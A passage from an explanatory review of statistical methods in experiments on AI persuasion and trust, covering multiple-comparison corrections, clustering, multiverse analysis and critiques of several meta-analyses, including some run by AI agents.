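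They did use Benjamini–Hochberg when they searched for participant characteristics that changed AI's advantage. Two of the 14 characteristics were significant. The advantage was 8.7 points among people who initially agreed less with the proposal and 3.7 among those who agreed more. It was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Both characteristics had p-values below 0.001, so they would also have been significant after a Bonferroni correction. Correcting the search but not the planned comparisons follows the rule about choosing a winner.

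In *Tailored to you*, the five-day trial of personalised chatbots, Akbulut and colleagues applied Benjamini–Hochberg to all preregistered outcomes together. Whether pooling the outcomes makes the correction stricter depends on which tests are included. The published q-values are consistent with a family of 28 tests. Six of these were highly significant but unrelated to personalisation. They showed, for example, that closeness grew over the week and that people who were comfortable asking for advice before the study were still comfortable afterwards.

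Such results make the correction more lenient for the other tests, because each one raises the rank, and therefore the limit, of every larger p-value. The only significant difference between conditions, in comfort with asking an expert, has a q-value of 0.030. Its p-value must be about 0.0075, seventh on the list. Without the six obvious results, it would be first in a family of 22, with a q-value of about 0.17. The trial's one confirmed effect of personalisation therefore depends on which tests were in the family.

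*Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), an experiment on trust in experts who use AI, groups its trust outcomes by who or what is trusted. Eight concern the human expert or trust in general, three the AI, and three the expert and AI as a team. It corrects for multiple comparisons within each group, separately for each effect in its three-factor design. The groups make sense, but correcting separately for each effect brings back part of the multiple-comparisons problem. If the researchers tested all seven effects of such a design, the eight outcomes in the first group would be tested in seven separately corrected families, one per effect. With no real effects and independent tests, the chance of a false finding in at least one family would be about 30%.

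*Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) tested 25 interactions per outcome, one for each pairing of five human and five AI personality traits. If no pairing mattered, uncorrected tests at the 5% level would produce 1.25 false positives per outcome on average. The paper uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction within groups of outcomes because its purpose is to describe a pattern, and a few false findings would harm that description less than missing most of the real ones. This is reasonable for exploratory work, but a company that wanted to match its staff with a particular AI personality would still need a new experiment on that pairing.

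*Too Late to Prune* (2026), an experiment on teams making creative decisions with generative AI, may have the most transparent of these policies. It preregistered Benjamini–Hochberg for its comparisons between conditions and also reports two stricter corrections, Holm and Westfall–Young. Westfall–Young repeatedly reassigns the conditions at random and records the smallest p-value each time. A result is significant only if fewer than 5% of the reshuffled datasets contain a p-value at least as small. Because this method accounts for how strongly the tests are correlated, it is usually less conservative than Holm when outcomes overlap.

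### Correct p-values come first

Every method in this section assumes that the original p-values are correct. In the first chatbot experiment, the analyst who treated 600 turns from 40 people as independent had a standard error 2.28 times too small. Suppose this analyst scores the turns for ten qualities and applies the Bonferroni limit of 0.005, which requires a difference of 2.81 standard errors. Because the analyst's standard errors are too small, a difference of only 2.81/2.28 = 1.23 correct standard errors meets that limit. If warmth has no effect, each test has a 22% chance of a false positive instead of 0.5%. With ten independent qualities, the chance of at least one false positive is 91%, even with the Bonferroni correction.

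Longer conversations make this worse. With 150 turns per person, each Bonferroni-corrected test would have a false positive rate of about 68%. Benjamini–Hochberg can't help either, because it only works if the p-values correctly reflect how often chance produces small ones. Schessl's transcript study, described earlier, is a real example.

The analyst therefore has to account for clustering first and then correct the resulting p-values. Westfall and Young's method can do both at once, provided it reassigns whole participants, or whole teams if the researchers randomised teams. Reshuffling single turns would again ignore the clustering.

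### Multiverse analysis

Correcting for multiple comparisons also requires a list of the tests, which researchers who made flexible choices in their analysis may not have. In a multiverse analysis, which Sara Steegen and colleagues proposed in 2016, researchers list the reasonable options for each decision in the analysis, run every combination and publish all the results.

Researchers testing the warm chatbot might score all turns, the last five or only the last one. They might keep or drop short conversations, adjust for initial trust or not, and score the transcripts with either of two LLMs, using any of three versions of the instructions. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 72 analyses. If the effect is between 3 and 5 points in all of them, these decisions hardly matter. If it is 5 points with one LLM and zero with the other, the result may reflect the scoring model rather than the chatbot.

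The 72 results come from the same participants, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. If there were no real effect, about 5% of valid analyses would be significant on average over many studies, but the share in any one study could easily be zero or 40%. To judge whether a share is surprising, researchers can randomly reassign participants to conditions many times, rerun all 72 analyses each time, and count how often the share of significant results is at least as large as the one they observed. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson included this kind of test in specification curve analysis, a closely related method.

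Researchers should also leave analyses they know to be wrong out of a multiverse, even if other papers use them. If warmth affects how long people talk, dropping short conversations may bias the comparison in half of the 72 analyses. Adding versions that treat turns as independent would produce many more significant results without adding any evidence.

The referee of the election study had asked for a multiverse analysis too, because the regressions seemed to differ in type and control variables. Rand declined, explaining that the two types of regression the referee had named were the same method applied to different outcomes, and that the only control variable was the participant's answer before the conversation. The supplement already contained preregistered checks, such as excluding people who failed attention tests. Rand's answer was reasonable for the main result, since few decisions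 were left to vary. A multiverse would have been more useful for the exploratory analysis of persuasion strategies, where the researchers had to choose which 27 strategies to look for and how to detect them.

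## Reviews and meta-analyses of persuasion and trust experiments

A meta-analysis combines many studies of the same question into one estimate, which reduces the influence of luck in any single experiment. But reviewers usually accept each study's standard error as published, so mistakes in the original analyses carry over into the combined estimate.

### How a meta-analysis weights its studies

Because studies use different scales, reviewers first divide each difference between groups by the standard deviation of the outcome. Hedges' g is this ratio with a slight correction for small samples. In the first chatbot experiment, the 4-point difference and standard deviation of 20 give a g of about 0.2.

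A random-effects meta-analysis allows the true effect to vary between studies, with a standard deviation called τ:

weight of a study = 1/(standard error² + τ²)

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared LLMs with human persuaders. It pooled 12 effects from seven papers, selected from 112 records, with 17,422 participants in total. The average effect size (g) was 0.02 in favour of LLMs, a non-significant difference (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09, p = 0.53).

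The 12 comparisons had between 300 and 4,511 participants. If they were weighted by precision alone, the largest would get about 26% of the total weight and the smallest about 2%. The published results imply a τ of about 0.1, and including it changes these weights to about 12% and 6%. The largest comparison therefore counts only about twice as much as the smallest, despite having 15 times as many participants.

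I² is the share of the variance in the observed effects that comes from real differences between studies instead of sampling error. Here it is 76%, which is high. But I² doesn't show how large the differences are, and if the studies are big enough, even trivial differences produce a high value. A prediction interval is more informative because it estimates where the true effect in a new, similar study would lie:

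prediction interval = average ± t × √(τ² + standard error of the average²)

With 12 effects, t is about 2.23, and the prediction interval runs from about −0.21 to 0.26. It is more than three times as wide as the confidence interval, so LLMs could be clearly better or clearly worse than humans in a particular setting. Hölbling and colleagues don't report a prediction interval. They describe their confidence interval as the "expected range of true effects", but a confidence interval shows only the uncertainty about the average effect.

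### When a study has ignored clustering

Suppose the first chatbot experiment enters a meta-analysis with the naive analyst's standard error, which is 0.08 in units of g instead of the correct 0.19. If reviewers weighted by precision alone, the experiment would get 5.2 times its proper weight, which is the design effect. With a τ of 0.1, it would get 2.7 times. Added to the 12 effects above, it would have 7% of the total weight instead of 3%.

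Understating variance also makes study results look more different than they are. If every study understated its variance by a factor of 5.2, I² would be about 1 − 1/5.2, or 81%, even if the true effect were the same everywhere. Reviewers might then try to explain differences that are only noise. The pooled average would be less affected, because a random-effects model treats the extra scatter as real variation and widens the confidence interval.

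Reviewers can correct a study's weight by multiplying its squared standard error by the design effect. If the study doesn't report an ICC, they can use one from a similar study.

### Twelve effects from seven papers

Hölbling and colleagues took 12 effects from seven papers, five of which supplied two each. They call all 12 independent because they took only one from each experiment. This rule prevents several outcomes from the same experiment from being counted separately. But experiments in the same paper often share a research team, a procedure and a way of choosing the human persuaders, so their true effects are probably similar, which would make the papers clusters.

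In the extreme case where all the real variation is between papers, a rough calculation from the sample sizes raises the standard error of the average from 0.036 to about 0.045. With seven clusters, the threshold for significance is 2.45 standard errors, and the confidence interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.13. The difference between LLMs and humans is still not significant, but the interval now includes a difference of 0.1 in favour of LLMs. Ignoring dependence may therefore have made the null result look more certain than it was.

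### Six coefficients for twelve effects

Hölbling and colleagues then looked for moderators, which are features of studies that might explain why their effects differ. The LLM, the format and the topic were not significant when tested separately. In a combined regression, they explained 82% of the variance between studies, and every coefficient was significant.

That regression has six coefficients, an intercept and five slopes. In an ordinary regression on pure noise, the expected share of variance explained is the number of slopes divided by one less than the number of observations. With five slopes and 12 observations, that is 5/11, or 45%. The figure of 82% already includes an adjustment for the number of coefficients, but the adjustment assumes 12 independent effects. In the following table, each row is one paper:

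| LLM | Format | Topic | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Conversation | Quiz | 1 |
| Claude | Conversation | Politics | 2 |
| GPT-4 | Conversation | Politics | 2 |
| GPT-4 | Single message | Health | 2 |
| GPT-3 | Single message | Propaganda | 1 |
| GPT-3 | Single message | Health | 2 |
| GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | Single message | Politics | 2 |

The regression groups GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, and quizzes with propaganda. Effects from the same paper therefore always have the same values for all three moderators, and the regression uses six coefficients to fit seven combinations of these values. With seven observations, moderators unrelated to the effects would still explain 5/6 of the variance (83%) on average.

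Even moderators with no influence could appear to explain at least the published 82% by chance. By a rough calculation, this would happen about half the time if effects from the same paper differed only by sampling error, and about 4% of the time if they were no more alike than effects from different papers. The truth is probably somewhere in between, so the 82% is weak evidence that these moderators matter.

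The individual coefficients are fragile too. The largest suggests that, relative to humans, LLMs are 0.49 standard deviations less persuasive in single messages than in conversations. But GPT-4 is the only model tested in both formats, and its conversations were about politics while its single messages were about health. The coefficient therefore depends heavily on comparing two papers, one of which is the debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues, which stood out for its small sample and large positive effect. The regression's intercept of 0.44 is an estimate for GPT-4 in a conversation about health, which none of the seven papers tested.

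A single coding decision could change these results. Hölbling and colleagues count seven single-message effects and five conversational ones when they describe the data, but eight and four when they analyze format. They warn that the combined model may be overfitted, meaning it fits noise. They still conclude in their abstract that the success of LLMs "depends strongly on how they are implemented".

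An earlier version, *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, included eight studies and 20,184 participants. Its average effect was almost the same, at 0.01, and its combined model explained 84% of the variance. I² was 65%, compared with 76% in the later version, and the I² remaining after the moderators was 14%, compared with 36%. With only 12 effects, changing one or two studies can alter these percentages considerably.

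Researchers can test moderators much better by randomising them within one experiment than by comparing separate experiments. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* randomised participants to conversations or static messages, but it didn't test whether conversation makes an LLM more persuasive by a larger margin than it would a human.

### Small studies with large effects

When small studies report larger effects than big ones, journals may have published only the small studies with impressive results. Egger's test checks for this pattern by regressing the effects on their standard errors, and Hölbling and colleagues found it (p = 0.018). They also used trim-and-fill, which estimates how many studies with weaker results are missing and adds imputed ones to restore the balance. It added none, and they concluded that the risk of publication bias was low.

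That conclusion seems too confident. Both methods have little power with 12 effects, and trim-and-fill can easily miss a real bias. But Egger's test doesn't prove publication bias. Live conversations cost more than single messages, so experiments that use them may have smaller samples, and their effects may be larger for reasons other than publication bias.

### The same question, answered automatically

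In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) had a team of AI agents repeat the meta-analysis. The agents found an average g of 0.143 (0.059 to 0.226) from 20 effects in eight papers. Taherinezhad and colleagues consider this close to the human result because the gap of 0.12 is within a tolerance of 0.20. However, that tolerance is ten times the human estimate, and the automated result is highly significant but the human one was not.

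The automated analysis also has a more serious problem with dependence. For each of two experiments on vaccination messages, it treats three ratings from the same participants as three separate effects. It also seems to include three other experiments twice, once under the title of a preprint and once under the title of the published article. Stanford Sociology's summary of the article, *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, describes three experiments with 4,829 people. The preprint by Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence can persuade humans on political issues*, reports three experiments with 4,836 people and the same two models.

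Excluding repeats, the 20 effects come from about 11 separate samples. If all effects had equal weight, the three duplicated experiments would make up 30% of the average instead of 18%. The agents' research question also allowed comparisons with any text not written by an LLM, so part of the difference from the human result could come from weaker comparison texts.

### Newer experiments have overtaken the average

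Hölbling and colleagues ended their search in May 2025, and five of their 12 effects come from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, an earlier meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, covered 121 experiments on AI communicators such as virtual assistants and robot journalists, and also found AI about as persuasive as humans overall. These averages describe the systems tested by then, and newer systems can be much more persuasive.

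*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites newer experiments in which AI was more persuasive than paid human persuaders and political consultants. The 2026 experiments with debaters and canvassers, described earlier, had more conversations than the seven papers had participants. In those experiments, AI beat every human group by 4.1 to 8.2 points, which would be a g of 0.16 to 0.33 if attitudes had a standard deviation of 25 points.

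Averaging the new evidence with the old would hide most of this change. With a τ of 0.1, even a very large study gets about the same weight as the largest earlier ones. Adding one study with an effect of 0.25 would raise the average from 0.02 to about 0.05. For questions about current AI, the newest large experiments are a better guide than an average over several generations of models.

### Modelling several effects per study

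Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, faced a larger problem with dependence among effects and handled it better. They collected 370 effects from 106 experiments in 74 papers, on tasks such as detecting fake reviews and classifying images. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

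With about 3.5 effects per experiment, treating all 370 as independent could have made the standard error almost half as large as it should be. Vaccaro and colleagues used a three-level model instead:

observed effect = average + experiment's own deviation + effect's own deviation + sampling error

The experiment's deviation works like a random intercept. Each effect also has its own deviation, which allows for real differences within an experiment, such as between two versions of an AI assistant.

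The basic model still treats the sampling errors as independent, which is wrong when several treatments share a control group. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, for example, the researchers compared messages from 24 models with one control group. If that group happened to have unusually low scores, all 24 models would look too persuasive. (This wouldn't create a false link with model size, because the error is the same for small and large models.)

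Robust variance estimation accounts for these shared errors with cluster-robust standard errors, treating each experiment as a cluster. These standard errors are valid even if the three-level model's assumptions about dependence within experiments are wrong, provided there are enough experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues had 106. Hölbling and colleagues had seven papers, so the method would be unreliable without a small-sample correction. They could more simply have averaged the effects within each paper.

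Vaccaro and colleagues also checked whether experiments from the same paper resemble each other. Grouping the effects by paper left the estimate almost unchanged, at −0.22, but raised its p-value from 0.005 to 0.017.

Some experiments measured accuracy on 500 images and others on 15, but the meta-analysis weights reflect only the variation between participants. An experiment with 15 images therefore gets too much weight if the aim is to generalise to other images.

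The other weakness comes from comparing each team with the better of the human and the AI. When the two are about equally good, the higher scorer has often been lucky, so the baseline is too high. If 50 people worked alone and the AI's own accuracy was known exactly, this would raise the baseline by about 0.06 standard deviations, which is too little to explain all of the −0.23.

### An update with 1,955 effects

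In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published their update on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*. They used AI agents to search for papers and extract data, and applied the same kind of statistical model as before to 1,955 effects from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, 0.45 to 0.61). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of the person alone or the AI alone (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18).

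The confidence interval for the first result is narrow because there were 451 experiments, but the effects vary widely. Judging from the interval's width, the standard deviation between experiments is about 0.8, so a prediction interval would run from about −1.1 to 2.2. If the true effects are normally distributed, AI would make people perform worse in about a quarter of similar experiments. For a manager deciding whether to introduce an AI tool, that range is more useful than the average.

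Egger's test showed that smaller experiments reported larger benefits over people working alone (p < 0.001), while trim-and-fill again added no studies. Unlike Hölbling and colleagues, Vaccaro and colleagues say that trim-and-fill can't determine whether there is publication bias. The 2024 analysis had found the same pattern when comparing with people alone, but not when comparing with the better of people or AI alone. This would make sense if researchers and journals mostly want to show that AI helps people.

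The moderator results are less certain. AI helped more when it explained its answers (p = 0.002), although explanations had made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. Dividing the work between human and AI was linked with better results relative to the better of the two working alone (p = 0.031). The researchers tested each moderator in a separate regression without correcting for multiple tests, and treated the differences as descriptive. The result for dividing the work would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for even two tests.

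Automated data extraction is another source of error. A second AI agent checked the numbers extracted from 30 papers and found no mistakes in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. However, if 9% of papers contained such errors, a random sample of 30 would still include no affected papers about 6% of the time. The second agent may also have missed mistakes.

### What reviews of trust research find

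A meta-analysis of trust would be difficult because researchers don't agree on what trust is. Ng and Zhang (2025) reviewed 40 articles in *Trust in AI chatbots* and found inconsistent definitions and measures.

*Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 articles that measured trust in AI with multi-item questionnaires. Thirteen started from Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust between people as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Another 13 gave no clear definition. Almost all the articles measured cognitive trust, which concerns competence and reliability, but only 24 measured affective trust, which concerns qualities such as care and benevolence. A study of a warm chatbot could easily find an effect on one kind of trust and none on the other.

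Different measures can also create apparent differences between studies. Random measurement error increases the standard deviation of the scores, which reduces g:

observed g = true g × √reliability

A true effect of 0.4 would appear as 0.38 on a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.9 but as 0.28 on a single question with a reliability of 0.5, and reviewers might attribute that difference to the chatbots. Combining questionnaires with measures of behaviour is even riskier. The experiments on AI advice showed that many people follow advisors they rate as unreliable, so an average of trust ratings and reliance may not describe either.

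*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers from two AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT. Of the 241 papers found that used the word "trustworthiness", only 43 met the review's criteria for studying it. These papers mostly covered technical qualities such as robustness and transparency, with less on the social setting in which people use a system. People may not trust a technically trustworthy system and may readily trust an untrustworthy one, so validating a technical measure doesn't validate a measure of trust.

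Ng and Zhang also call for more longitudinal studies. Aquilino and colleagues describe cognitive trust as developing gradually with knowledge of the other party, so a single session can hardly capture it. The month-long trials described earlier also show that first impressions of a chatbot can fade while attachment to it grows.

### Who checks the statistics?

These three reviews examine how researchers define and measure trust or trustworthiness. They weren't designed to check whether the studies had enough participants or used the right unit of analysis. The audits of statistical practice in earlier sections cover neuroscience and psychology articles published before LLM chatbots were in wide use. Schessl's survey covers conversations with LLMs, but only for dependence between turns. None of these audits shows how often dialogue studies are too small, ignore shared partners or lose different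 kinds of participants from different conditions.

Schessl's survey is also small. If its roughly 30 papers were a random sample, the share of such papers that don't correct for dependence could be from about 70% to 95%. An audit of 200 randomly chosen papers would reduce that uncertainty to about 5 percentage points either way. For each paper, the auditors could record the number of participants and partners, the unit of randomisation, the unit of analysis and the dropout in each condition. Where the data are public, they could also calculate the ICC, which would help researchers plan studies and correct the weights in future meta-analyses.
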